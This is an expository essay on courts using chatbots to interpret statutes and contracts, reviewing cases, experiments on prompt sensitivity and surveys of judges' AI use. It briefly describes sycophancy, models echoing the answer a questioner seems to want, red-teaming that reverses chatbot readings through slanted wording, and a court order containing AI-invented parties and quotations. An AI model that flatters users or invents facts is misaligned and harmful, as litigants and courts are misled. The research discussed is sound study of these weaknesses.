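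In *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025), the judges used a chatbot to assess what is common knowledge, rather than what a word means. Niya Ross had left her dog in a parked car in Washington for about an hour and twenty minutes on a 98-degree day, with all four windows open a few inches. The D.C. Court of Appeals reversed her conviction for animal cruelty by two votes to one, because prosecutors had not proved how hot the car was or that the dog showed signs of distress. The judges disagreed about whether common knowledge could fill that gap in the evidence.

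Judge Deahl, who dissented, asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in such conditions, and the answer was an unequivocal yes. For comparison, he asked about a German shepherd left outside for five hours at 25 degrees, the facts of an older case in which the court had overturned a conviction. This time the answer was that it depends.

The majority replied in a footnote by asking ChatGPT about a car from an earlier case. The court had held in that case that common sense could not establish that a ten-year-old Dodge was worth at least $1,000, but ChatGPT put its likely value at $3,000 to $5,000. When Deahl asked whether the car was worth more than $1,000 "beyond a reasonable doubt", ChatGPT answered that it depended on mileage and condition, so both sides had found support in the same product. Deahl's question about the dog also left out the shade of a nearby tree, which the majority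 thought important and he thought slight.

Deahl himself wrote that ChatGPT is "definitely not" a good proxy for common knowledge. Judge Howard, in a separate opinion, approved of how both colleagues had used it, because neither had let it make the decision. His main worry was confidentiality. For example, a judge who uploads the briefs before the court announces which judges will hear the case could reveal that he or she is one of them.

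Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* that judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan have also used chatbots to interpret law. They expect the practice to grow.

### The argument for asking

Newsom's argument in *Snell* starts from the ordinary-meaning rule. If everyday usage counts, evidence of how people talk is relevant, and models learn from far more of it than dictionary editors use. GPT-3.5 Turbo was trained on 400 to 500 billion words, from novels and dissertations to gossip and comment threads, while Merriam-Webster's editors work from a database of more than 70 million words. Newsom infers that a model's answer can serve as a statistical prediction of how ordinary people use a word.

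Models also use context. They distinguish the bat in an attic from the bat in a baseball player's hands, and they can handle phrases that dictionaries leave out. Newsom knew of no reputable dictionary with an entry for "physically restrained". Rosenbaum defined each word and combined the definitions, which worked for that phrase, but Newsom pointed out in *Deleon* that this method would fail for "white noise".

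Newsom adds that models are cheap, so a litigant without a research budget can use the same tool as the judge. He also notes that a judge can publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges who quote one dictionary rarely explain why they passed over another. He thinks models are probably harder to manipulate than dictionaries if judges disclose what they asked. Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, law professors who had already argued that models could help courts read contracts, add in *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) that models do not get bored or tired and have no motive to favour one reading.

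Lawyers have two other empirical methods. In corpus linguistics, a researcher searches a large collection of real text and counts how people use a word. In a survey, the researcher asks people what they take the word to mean.

| Source | What it provides | Cost | Choices left to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Editors' summaries of recorded uses | Low | Which dictionary and which sense |
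| Corpus | Examples of real use | Time and training | Which collection, what to search for, how to count |
| Survey | Answers from living speakers | High | Whom to ask and how to word the question |
| Chatbot | New text based on patterns in its training data | Low or none | Which model, wording and settings; how many runs |

Newsom prefers models to surveys, which he calls wildly impractical, and to corpora, whose compilers have to choose what to include. But a losing party can inspect and dispute the examples in a corpus or the answers in a survey. Newsom concedes that it is next to impossible to find out which texts a model drew on for a particular answer. Repeating a query can also be difficult. Google, for example, had replaced Bard before he published the opinion that quotes it.

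He proposed that judges consider a model's answer alongside dictionaries and the usual rules of interpretation, not that a model should decide a case. He himself noticed that when he asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan", the answer mentioned only a sled, though in parts of the South and Midlands of the United States the word can also mean a knitted cap. This small case of ambiguity collapse would matter to a Tennessee shopkeeper whose insurance covered a stock of toboggans.

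### What is the answer a sample of?

Newsom's inference works only if a chatbot's answer is a fair summary of how people use a word. Waldon and colleagues, a team of linguists, computer scientists and a law professor, reject that premise. They call several beliefs myths, including that training data reflect natural language use and that chatbots can generalise accurately about those data.

One difficulty is that a chatbot asked what a word means may draw more on dictionaries, encyclopaedias and company websites than on the writing of the millions of people who use the word without defining it. This is because the likely continuation of a question about meaning is a definition. Asked about "landscaping", for example, it may rely more on web pages headed "What is landscaping?" than on ordinary sentences like "we did some landscaping and put in a trampoline".

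The answers that Newsom printed have traces of this. Bard's definition of landscaping added that it can be a do-it-yourself project or a job for a professional company, and that the cost depends on the size of the project. Landscaping firms write this way on their websites, and they have a commercial reason to define their services broadly. One of ChatGPT's answers in *Deleon* described physical restraint as a serious measure, typically a last resort, whose usual goal is to prevent harm. That sounds like a hospital's policy on restraining patients and has little to do with robbery. Nobody can trace these sentences to their sources, so this evidence is only suggestive. But Newsom saw little reason to worry that people online choose their words in ways that would skew the data, and advertising seems to be one such reason.

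Preference training makes a model's answers less like a sample of ordinary speech. *Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) summarises a reply to Newsom by the legal scholars Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert. Lee and Egbert argue that too little is known about the training data to call it representative, and that many of the people who rate answers are not native English speakers, which has unpredictable effects. Using native speakers would not solve the problem, because raters usually reward clear and helpful answers. They may prefer a tidy definition even if speakers are divided about the word.

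Newsom came to see the variation among his 30 answers as a strength. If he asked millions of people what "physically restrained" means, he reasoned, they would also answer in different words around a common core. The comparison is weak because the two kinds of variation have different causes. People's answers differ because they learned the language in different places and from different people. A chatbot's answers to one repeated question differ mainly because of random sampling, which a lower temperature setting would nearly eliminate without any change in how Americans speak. If a third of the public thought that a pointed gun restrains a cashier, the chatbot would not necessarily give that answer a third of the time.

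Dates are another problem, which Newsom raised himself. Courts usually want the meaning a text had when the legislature adopted it. The robocall law dates from 1991, before anyone had sent a text message, and most of what people have written online about telephone calls is much more recent. A researcher can limit a corpus search to the years around 1991, but it is hard to check whether a chatbot told to answer as of 1991 has done so.

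Dictionaries have some of these weaknesses, since their editors also work largely from published writing. A chatbot's definition can still have value despite these objections, but it is probably better treated as an unsigned dictionary entry, which may be well written and even correct, than as a poll result.

### Who chooses the question?

Newsom later decided that his first question, about landscaping in general, was the right one, and that asking about the trampoline might have been a mistake. The general question has the advantage of leaving the decision to the judge, but it may not help much with a close case. ChatGPT's definition of landscaping was so wide that almost any visible change to a yard would fit it. In *Deleon*, one of Claude's ten answers counted blocking a person's path as physical restraint. Robbers can block a path without touching anyone, and they did so in some of the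 cases where appeals courts read the guideline broadly.

Waldon and colleagues deliberately tried to get chatbots to give biased answers about ordinary meaning, and found that very subtle changes in wording could reverse the answer. A judge might make such a change unintentionally. They advise judges not to ask chatbots directly what a legal text means, although a judge could ask for arguments he or she has overlooked. By that standard, Bard's answer about the trampoline was the most useful in the case, because it set out a broad and a narrow definition that the parties could argue about.

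Publishing the questions, as Newsom did, makes prompt shopping easier to spot, but only if the judge or lawyer also reports the attempts that gave unwelcome answers. Someone citing a dictionary can also leave out the ones with unwelcome definitions, but there are far more ways to word a question than there are dictionaries.

Pruss and Allen's objection would apply even to a model that predicted public opinion perfectly. They use a standard example from legal philosophy, a sign reading "no vehicles in the park". A baby stroller fits one dictionary definition of "vehicle", a means of carrying or transporting something. But most people reading the sign would not call a stroller a vehicle, and fewer still would if they thought about the harm the sign is meant to prevent. Someone has to decide whether to ask what the word means on its own, on the sign, or in light of the sign's purpose, and that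 decision can settle the case before anyone consults a model.

In 2022, a Florida judge struck down the federal mask mandate for public transport. The ruling depended partly on the word "sanitation", which can mean cleaning something or keeping it clean. Masks fit only the second sense, and the judge found that the first was more common. Two later studies found the opposite. A model might correctly report which sense is more common across all writing, but that does not establish which sense a public health statute uses. Similarly, a "bat" in an attic is probably an animal, even if newspapers mostly use the word for wooden bats.

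Pruss and Allen also argue that it would be undemocratic to let a prediction of popular opinion determine what the law means. The objection applies to surveys and corpora as much as to models. It will not persuade a judge who thinks that ordinary readers' understanding binds a court and only wants a better way to find out what that understanding is.

### Hiding a term and asking for it back

Researchers can ask people how they read a sentence and compare their answers with a model's prediction, and some have found a fair match. It is harder to check whether a reading is legally correct. Arbel and Hoffman quote the objection from James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein that "there is no accessible source of ground truth for legal meaning". Without such a source, a model's interpretation may seem impressive only because it is fluent.

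Arbel and Hoffman responded by creating a test with known answers. They took real contracts, hid a clause that the parties had agreed on, and described a dispute that the clause would resolve. Readers saw the rest of the contract and chose among four outcomes. The researchers could then mark each choice right or wrong by checking it against the hidden clause.

One contract is between a talent agency and a rapper, who is to receive $40,000 for a concert. He slips and injures himself shortly before the show, and the agency still wants its commission. The hidden clause gives the agency its commission even if the show does not take place, unless the agency's gross negligence caused the cancellation. The second contract is a fee agreement between an injured worker and a law firm. The worker accepts a settlement without telling the lawyers. In the third, a tea company forecasts that it will need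 110,000 extra bottles and then refuses to take them.

| Readers | Sample | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25% |
| Lay readers | 465 people | 55% |
| Law students | 77 people | Slightly higher |
| Lawyers and judges | 48 people | 59% |
| Six models | 120 runs | 88% |

The models' scores ranged from 70 percent for GLM 5.1 to 100 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. On the concert contract, only 32 percent of lay readers were right, while the leading models scored above 90 percent. Another section of that contract stated that a cancellation does not affect the agency's right to commission. It didn't say how much the agency would get or what would happen if the agency was at fault, but a careful reader who found the sentence had most of the answer. Some of the models' lead may therefore come from reading every line of a dull document. That is useful, but it is different from working out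 an unwritten intention.

A follow-up question tested whether readers had understood the clause or only guessed who won. About 26 percent of people got both questions right, and models did about twice as well. But in the 84 runs on the bottle contract where models correctly answered that the tea company must pay, they never picked the right price. They nearly always chose the price listed at the front of the contract, although the hidden clause set a different one.

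Arbel and Hoffman then tested where the models' success came from. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, accuracy fell from 88 to 60 percent, so the surrounding text affected the answers. When they gave the models only the contract's title, accuracy was still 68 percent. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the models kept about two-thirds of their advantage over chance without the contract's text. Arbel and Hoffman likewise estimate that two-thirds of the success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the language of the particular contract.

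Arbel and Hoffman repeated the test on 119 commercial contracts, mostly filed in 2026. Two of the models could have seen only a handful of these in training. Accuracy was 87 percent overall, but it ranged from 98 percent for promissory notes, which follow standard forms, to 61 percent for indemnification clauses, which parties tend to negotiate. The models were right 94 percent of the time when the hidden clause followed the usual market or legal rule, and 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. Arbel and Hoffman call this comparison suggestive because a model sorted the clauses into usual and unusual.

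Sixty percent is well above chance, and a model that only repeated standard terms would have scored close to zero on the unusual clauses. Arbel and Hoffman also point out that no human group scored higher. But the people in the study read only the three original contracts, so nobody knows how lawyers would have done on the unusual clauses.

The errors also bear on Newsom's advice to ask several models, because models that all default to the usual rule do not give independent answers. All six got the same five contracts wrong, and the classification marked each of the five hidden clauses as a reversal of the usual rule. One licence, for example, let the licensee pass its rights on to anyone without the owner's consent. In two of the five contracts, all six models chose the same wrong answer.

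In a separate set of 145 agreements, Arbel and Hoffman looked at disputes that models usually got wrong when given only the description. Adding the contract raised accuracy from 26 to 49 percent. The gain shows that the models used the text, but 49 percent is no better than chance on a yes-or-no question.

For contracts, the experiment is a good answer to the claim that nobody can test a model's interpretations. It also undermines a common assumption among contract scholars that a document offers little evidence about points it does not mention, so judges must fall back on policy. Arbel and Hoffman propose that courts treat a model's prediction as evidence that either side can contest. They also suggest that parties name a model in the contract, as they already name a governing law, so that neither side can pick a favorable one after a dispute begins. Such a clause would still leave the wording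 of the question open.

The case for contracts also has limits. The parties wrote the clause that the test hides, and other parts of the document may allude to it, but a real gap often exists because the parties never considered the point or could not agree on it. Arbel and Hoffman accept that their test provides little evidence about cases where the parties disagreed or did not want a court to supply the term.

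### From contracts to statutes

Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the method might extend to wills, treaties, patents and "maybe even" statutes. Their own account of contract law gives a reason for the "maybe": lawyers broadly agree that interpreting a contract should give the parties what they intended, but they have no such agreement about statutes. A model that restored a hidden clause of a statute would have predicted what the drafters wrote. Newsom wants to know what ordinary readers understand, and a high score on the first task would not show that a model is good at the second.

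Legislators also often disagree. When they cannot agree on a point, they may leave it out or choose a vague word so that the bill can pass, which leaves no shared intention for a model to recover. Two companies can name a model in their contract, but the public has no such choice with a statute. Deleon, for example, had no say in which chatbot Newsom consulted about his sentence.

The drop in accuracy for unusual terms is probably the most serious problem. Legislatures often pass statutes to replace the usual rule. If models make the same kind of mistake with statutes as with contracts, their errors will tend to restore the rule that the legislature meant to change. Nobody seems to have tested this on statutes. Researchers could use newly enacted laws that the models have not seen, though success would only show that a model can predict drafters.

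The consent clause in the 1991 robocall law would be a hard test. Suppose a researcher hid the clause from a model and asked what form the consent must take. The correct answer is that the clause does not specify a form, but a reader could hardly infer the senators' concession to telemarketers from the rest of the law. The FCC's later phrase, "prior express written consent", would probably also appear many times in the model's training data. If the model answered that consent must be in writing, it would attribute the agency's later policy to the 1991 Congress, and a judge who already thought written consent sensible would have little reason to check.

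## Does a model give the same reading when the question is reworded?

Judge Newsom asked three chatbots the same question about physical restraint ten times each to test whether their answers changed from run to run. He kept the wording fixed, so he did not learn whether rewording the question would change the answers. Opposing lawyers rarely word a question the same way. If a chatbot's reading of an insurance policy changes when a lawyer asks "Is he not covered?" instead of "Is he covered?", its answer depends more on the lawyer's wording than on the policy. Computer scientists call this tendency *prompt sensitivity*, and they had found it in many other tasks before anyone tested for it in law.

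James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that models used as interpreters do not always give consistent answers, and that even a consistent answer may be a poor measure of what people understand. Purushothama and colleagues looked for both weaknesses in the most extensive experiment on the subject so far, presented at a conference in Montreal in June 2026.

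### Nine questions about one GPS navigator

Steve's car insurance covers damage to his car and to "car accessories (while in or on the car)". A minor accident damages the GPS navigator inside the car. Whether he can claim for it depends on whether a GPS navigator counts as an accessory.

This is one of 138 short scenarios that Brandon Waldon and three other researchers published in 2023, based on 46 situations under real insurance policies. They asked more than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States whether the policies covered the losses, and got about 30 answers for each scenario.

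Purushothama and colleagues gave the same scenarios to 15 models. Eight were Meta's Llama 3 models, a base and an instruction-tuned version in each of four sizes. The others ranged from GPT-2, released in 2019, to GPT-4. Every question began by asking the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand the disputed term, which in Steve's case was "accessory". The researchers varied the rest of the question in nine ways.

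| Rest of the question | Reply that means "covered" | Out of line |
|---|---|---|
| Is Steve covered by the insurance—yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is Steve covered by the insurance—no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is Steve not covered by the insurance—yes or no? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree with the statement, "Steve is covered by the insurance"—yes or no? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree with the following statement: "Steve is not covered by the insurance"—yes or no? | No | 50% |
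| Do you disagree with the following statement: "Steve is covered by the insurance"—yes or no? | No | 61% |
| Do you disagree with the following statement: "Steve is not covered by the insurance"—yes or no? | Yes | 44% |
| Is Steve covered by the insurance? Options: A. Steve is covered. B. Steve is not covered. | A | 39% |
| Is Steve covered by the insurance? Options: A. Steve is not covered. B. Steve is covered. | B | 24% |

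Because there are nine wordings and only two possible readings, every model has a majority reading of every scenario. The last column shows how often a wording produced the other reading, across all 15 models and 138 scenarios.

A model gave the same reading for all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. Nine coin tosses all land the same way about once in 256 tries, so 2,070 sets of tosses would produce about eight such results. The researchers had set the temperature to zero, which rules out random sampling as the cause of the variation. With the largest Llama models, changing "is covered" to "is not covered" in the question about agreement moved the share of "covered" readings by about 45 percentage points.

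Some models' answers hardly changed from one scenario to the next. When asked the plain question in the first row, three models gave the same answer for all 138 scenarios, and another three gave the same answer for at least 127. The researchers compare these models to stopped clocks. One of the first three, the instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), answered "not covered" every time. It also produced three of the nine unanimous results, so even those are weak evidence that a model based its answers on the policy.

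The base version of that Llama model had answered "covered" 80 times out of 138, and later training reduced this to zero. This is a problem for Newsom's argument that models can report ordinary usage because they learn from so much ordinary text, since both versions had learned from the same text. In Google's Gemma family, later training instead raised the number of "covered" answers from 39 to 131.

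### A habit of saying yes

The figure of 9 in 2,070 exaggerates how unstable the models' understanding of words like "accessory" is. If a model answered "yes" to every yes-or-no question and "A" to every list of options, its answers would count as "covered" under five of the wordings and "not covered" under the other four, so they would never be unanimous. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama came close to this pattern, splitting five to four in 129 of the 138 scenarios. Such a model would be useless to a judge, but it has no reading of the policy that could change, so its inconsistency does not show how a better model handles a disputed word.

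Some of the questions are also hard for people. Most readers have to read "Do you disagree with the following statement: Steve is not covered" twice, as the researchers acknowledge. They kept it to see how models handle a complicated question that means the same as a simple one.

GPT-4 was by far the most consistent model. At least seven of the nine wordings agreed in 125 of its 138 scenarios, although all nine agreed in only five scenarios. When the researchers repeated the count without the four most troublesome wordings, GPT-4's answers to the remaining five all agreed in 92 scenarios, or two-thirds. This second count overstates the models' consistency, because the researchers chose which wordings to drop after seeing the results. One of the four was the simple list with "Steve is covered" as option A, which no reader would find confusing.

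The choice of models is a more serious limitation. Apart from GPT-4, the experiment covered only base models and models with little further training, none larger than 70 billion parameters. The researchers chose them because base models are the best test of Newsom's argument, which relies on the amount of text that models are trained on. The results are good evidence against that argument, but we can infer much less from them about the chatbots that judges were using by 2026.

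The questions also differ from a judge's because the cue "Final answer is:" called for a one-word reply. Recording only the first token worked well technically, matching more than 97 percent of the largest base Llama's full replies when the researchers read them. But the cue left no room for a model to work through the policy first, or to distinguish a broad definition from a narrow one, as Bard did. *Thomson* (2026) describes an insurance task of the same size in *LegalBench*, a public collection of legal tests, that permits a third answer, "it's ambiguous". The task counts that answer as correct where people disagreed strongly, which seems fairer to a cautious model.

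### How close were the models to people?

To compare the models with people, Purushothama and colleagues needed a number for each model's leaning in each scenario. They took the probability of "covered" minus the probability of "not covered" and called the difference Δ, which runs from −1 to 1. If a model's leaning matched public opinion perfectly, the share of people answering "covered" would be

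share = 0.5 + 0.5Δ

They then calculated R², which measures how much of the variation in people's answers across the scenarios a straight line based on the model's leaning can account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). They also measured how often a model's leaning predicted the majority's answer. The table gives the results for the wording that suited each model best.

| Reader | "Covered" answers to the plain question | R² | Matches with the human majority |
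|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of people | 84 of 138 | | |
| GPT-4 | 77 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 59 | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, instruction-tuned | 75 | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0 | 0.20 | 67% |
| Llama 1B, instruction-tuned | 138 | 0.01 | 38% |
| Always "covered" | 138 | | 61% |

Larger models did better, and only the top two in the table had an R² above 0.5. GPT-4's 83 percent is clearly better than the 61 percent from always answering "covered", but it is slightly generous because the researchers used the human responses to choose the cut-off between the two answers, which for GPT-4 was −0.25 instead of zero. A judge would not have those responses and would see only "yes" or "no". The scenarios had been public since 2023, so 14 of the 15 models could have been trained on them, which might also have raised their scores.

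GPT-4's probabilities were much more extreme than people's opinions. The line that fits its answers is roughly

share = 0.56 + 0.26Δ

When GPT-4 put all its probability on "not covered", this line predicts that about 30 percent of people still thought the policy covered the loss. A judge who got a flat "no" would not have known about this disagreement. An earlier study of the same scenarios by Waldon's team found a similar problem. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, predicted more agreement among people than there was, though a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the error.

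In one scenario, a sculptor named Belinda has home insurance that covers damage from a sudden "flow of water from an internal source". She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and paint runs through the floor and damages her walls. Only 17 percent of people thought the policy covered this, but GPT-4's answer leaned heavily towards "covered", with a Δ of 0.85.

GPT-4's instructions were to consider only how ordinary speakers would understand "internal source". A bathtub is an internal source, so the answer fits the instructions even though paint is not water. The people in the earlier study had no such instruction. They read the policy and the story, then answered whether the claim was covered. Some of the gap between GPT-4 and people may therefore come from the difference between the two questions. An easy test would be to give GPT-4 the question that people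 saw.

People also saw only one wording, which was not one of the nine, and unlike the models they could answer "can't decide". So the experiment shows that rewording the question changes the models' answers, but not how much it would change people's. To find out, researchers could give each of the nine questions to a separate group. People would probably have trouble with "disagree" and "not covered" in the same sentence. It seems less likely that many would answer differently because "yes or no" had become "no or yes", as the models did in some scenarios.

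Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that scores 83 percent, and so is wrong one time in six, defeats its purpose, particularly when it gives no reliable sign of which answers are doubtful. They also discuss a study by Eric Martínez that reached a more favourable conclusion from similar numbers. He put questions about ordinary meaning from real court cases to judges, lawyers, laypeople and models. GPT-4 agreed with the lay majority in 78 percent of cases, and in 83 percent of those where laypeople had a clear majority. Martínez concluded that models can match the lay consensus at least as often as courts do.

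Comparing models with courts makes sense, because a judge who does not use a model still has to decide what the words mean. It would also be unreasonable to expect a model to agree perfectly with the people in the insurance study. If 55 percent of the public thought that a policy covered a loss, most people in a sample of 30 would think the opposite nearly a quarter of the time. But a model can be right as often as a court and still be easier to manipulate, since a litigant can try several wordings on a chatbot before choosing which answer to cite.

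### Two thousand paraphrases

The law professor Jonathan Choi tested rewording on five contract disputes from an earlier paper by Arbel and Hoffman, who had tried 20 machine-written paraphrases. Choi had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each dispute, including the question and the disputed term, and measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers changed. As Arbel and Hoffman quote him, he found models' judgments "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". Output processing here means how the researcher turns a model's text or probabilities into a single answer.

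Choi's method usefully includes many wordings that a lawyer might use. But as Purushothama and colleagues point out, some of the paraphrases changed the question's meaning as well as its wording. Replacing the disputed term with a synonym can change what the contract means, and then a different answer may be correct. With only five disputes, the results could also depend heavily on which contracts Choi used.

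Arbel and Hoffman reply that Choi reports how widely the probabilities spread, but what matters is how often the model's answer changes. Suppose a model gives "covered" a probability of 95 percent under one wording and 65 percent under another. The spread is large, but "covered" is the likelier answer both times. A much smaller change, from 52 to 48 percent, would reverse the answer.

This is a good point if the judge always gets the likelier answer, but chatbots usually sample their answers, so the spread would still matter to someone who asked only once. In the first example, that person's chance of getting "not covered" would rise from one in twenty to about one in three, although the verdict had not flipped in Arbel and Hoffman's sense.

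In the insurance experiment, which used different disputes, 18 percent of GPT-4's answers across all nine wordings went against its own majority reading of the scenario. Without the four most troublesome wordings, the figure was 7 percent. An honest user who asked GPT-4 a simple question would therefore usually have got the same reading as from other simple wordings. Arbel and Hoffman found similar stability in their test with hidden contract clauses, where newer models gave the same answer under various prompts.

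### Shopping for an answer

A flip rate of 7 percent is less reassuring if the person asking can reword the question and try again. In the insurance experiment, GPT-4 gave both answers in 46 of the 138 scenarios across the five simpler wordings, and in 133 across all nine. In those scenarios, a policyholder's lawyer could present one answer and the insurer's lawyer the other, and both could truthfully say it came from GPT-4.

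This practice, *prompt shopping*, would probably work best in the cases that reach court. Disputes go to trial when both sides have a plausible reading, and slightly rewording the question is more likely to change a model's answer when it gives the two readings similar probabilities.

Waldon and colleagues used *red-teaming*, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail, to find the subtle rewordings that reversed chatbots' answers. They started from Newsom's questions about landscaping and physical restraint, and they call the danger "prejudiced prompting". They tested only two disputes and tailored the rewordings to each. The experiment shows that someone who wants a particular answer can get it, but it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary question goes wrong.

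A lawyer can influence a model's answer with an ordinary question. Earlier research on *sycophancy*, models' tendency to give users the answers they seem to want, found that asking a model whether it agrees with a claim can change its response. A policyholder's lawyer might naturally ask, "Do you agree that a trampoline is landscaping?" A judge who already leans toward that reading might ask the same question and take the reply as independent support.

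Arbel and Hoffman argued in their earlier paper that a model need not be perfectly accurate, as long as it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. Surveys are the best comparison. A lawyer can slant a survey question too, but trying another prompt takes seconds, and the failed attempts can disappear when the lawyer closes the window.

In a trial, the opposing lawyer can also query the model. If the insurer's lawyer types in a fair rewording and gets the opposite result, the judge learns that the model does not settle the question, and perhaps that the case is close. A judge who consults a chatbot privately has no opponent to test the wording, and the parties may not find out about it until the decision is published, if at all. Waldon and colleagues recommend using several models and prompts and recording the settings, which would help a judge working alone.

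### The same question again

A model's replies can also vary when the same prompt is repeated. In *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, Engel and McAdams ran every prompt 100 times on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because they considered a distribution of replies better evidence than one answer. They asked whether "vehicle" includes things such as a bus, a bicycle or a skateboard, and compared the replies with law professor Kevin Tobia's survey of more than 2,800 English speakers.

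Asking a model the same question 100 times reduces the effect of chance on the result, but it doesn't correct for a leading question. Engel and McAdams first tried several wordings and continued with the one that worked best, which asked what the model believed and had it reply on a rating scale. That was reasonable because they had a survey to check against. A court interpreting a new word has no such survey to help it choose a wording. If it did, it could use the survey instead of the model.

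Kruse (2026) proposes to solve the problem with an "Ordinary Meaning Bot" whose prompt users cannot change. He had GPT-4o play each of the 2,835 people in Tobia's survey, with realistic demographic details, and found no statistically significant difference between the simulated and real answers.

A locked prompt would stop litigants from choosing the wording that favors them, and it is probably the most practical idea in this debate. But any slant its author introduced would affect every case in which a court used the bot. The evidence that a locked prompt works also comes from one much-studied word. Tobia published his survey in 2020, so GPT-4o could have learned the results in training, a concern that Kruse addresses. Terms from recent statutes, with new surveys that no model has seen, would make a better test. Finding no significant difference also does not prove that the two sets of answers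 match, since a test can miss a real difference, especially with few comparisons.

Keeping the prompt the same would not stop the model's answers from varying between runs either. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial models summaries of court cases and asked which side should win. They found significant instability in the answers even when the model and prompt didn't change. The models had to weigh every issue in a case, which is a broader task than interpreting one term. But they used a reasoning step, so reasoning does not guarantee a stable answer.

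### Do reasoning models fix the problem?

A *reasoning model* writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. This should help with questions like "Do you disagree that Steve is not covered?", because the model can first restate the question in simpler words. None of the 15 models in the insurance experiment were reasoning models.

In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), Dawson Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. They used materials based on the insurance scenarios, collected new answers from people, and tried fewer wordings than the original experiment. With reasoning, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording, according to Purushothama and colleagues' summary, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's.

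This is probably the most relevant result for a court in late 2026. It changes the argument because much of the inconsistency in the original experiment seems to come from using older models and models that answer without reasoning first. But GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest models, and we don't yet know whether its successors agree better with ordinary readers. Greater skill would not necessarily help, because a model that reasons carefully about an insurance clause may read it as a lawyer would. That is an advantage in many legal tasks but a drawback when the court wants to know what laypeople understand.

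Steadier answers could also make disagreement among people harder to see. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied tasks outside law in which people label texts and often differ. They warn against replacing those people with reasoning models when the disagreement matters, as it often does in law. If the public divides 60 to 40 on whether a GPS navigator is an accessory, a judge may reasonably conclude that ordinary meaning does not decide the case and turn to the purpose of the policy. The judge would get the impression that the question is settled if a model answered "covered" under all nine wordings.

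*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared people's and models' answers to 25 legal questions about what is reasonable. The models' typical answers were mostly within the range of people's, but the models' answers varied less. On 19 of the questions, the models' answers were systematically higher or lower than people's, though the difference was extreme on only four. A judge who consulted several models about a reasonable time or price might therefore find their answers close together and mistake that for agreement among the public.

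## What happens when models help judges decide cases?

Judge Newsom asked chatbots about one phrase at a time and decided the rest of each case himself. If a judge also asks a model to summarise the evidence, recommend a winner or draft the ruling, the model's tendencies can affect far more than the meaning of a word. In September 2023, Lord Justice Colin Birss of the Court of Appeal in London drew international attention when he described using generative AI to help write a judgment (Avery, 2026). He had asked ChatGPT for a summary of the law and found it "jolly useful".

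### Who uses models, and for what?

The best figures on judges' use of AI come from the United States. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in late 2025. Of the 112 who replied, more than 60 percent had used at least one AI tool for judicial work, but only 22.4 percent, or about 25 judges, used one daily or weekly. Legal research was the most common use, and a third of the judges let their staff use AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026).

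LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reported a response rate of 22.3 percent. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer, so the true share of users could be lower. But judges cannot report AI use that their clerks or interns haven't told them about.

Every judge surveyed for a report by the National Center for State Courts, a research organisation, used generative AI, but it had sought out early adopters, so the figure doesn't measure how common the practice is. The judges benefited most from using AI for administrative work such as drafting speeches, and some also used it to summarise long filings or draft written work, according to Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks*. The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026) reported that Daniel Ho and Helena Lyng-Olsen also found courts using AI for both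 administrative and judicial tasks.

Private arbitration may come to rely on AI sooner than courts do, and to a greater extent. The American Arbitration Association has developed an AI-driven platform for resolving disputes, and such systems could be much faster and cheaper than a human arbitrator.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and a Polish model on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which hears disputes over public contracts. The office that supports the chamber wanted to know how far models could help its members. The models did satisfactorily on the 50 multiple-choice questions, but none passed the written part, in which candidates have two hours to analyse a case and write a judgment. Their weaknesses included wrong citations and poor argument. When a model graded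 the judgments, its marks often differed from those of the official examiners. The best models of late 2026 might well pass, but a high score on legal knowledge would not be enough to show that they would.

### Rulings with invented facts

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case. It cited statements from four people who do not appear in the record and attributed to the law four phrases that it does not contain, including "critical race theory" and "institutional bias". Wingate later explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity and that an early draft had reached the public docket by mistake. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after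 judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that the corrected order still cited a case that does not exist.

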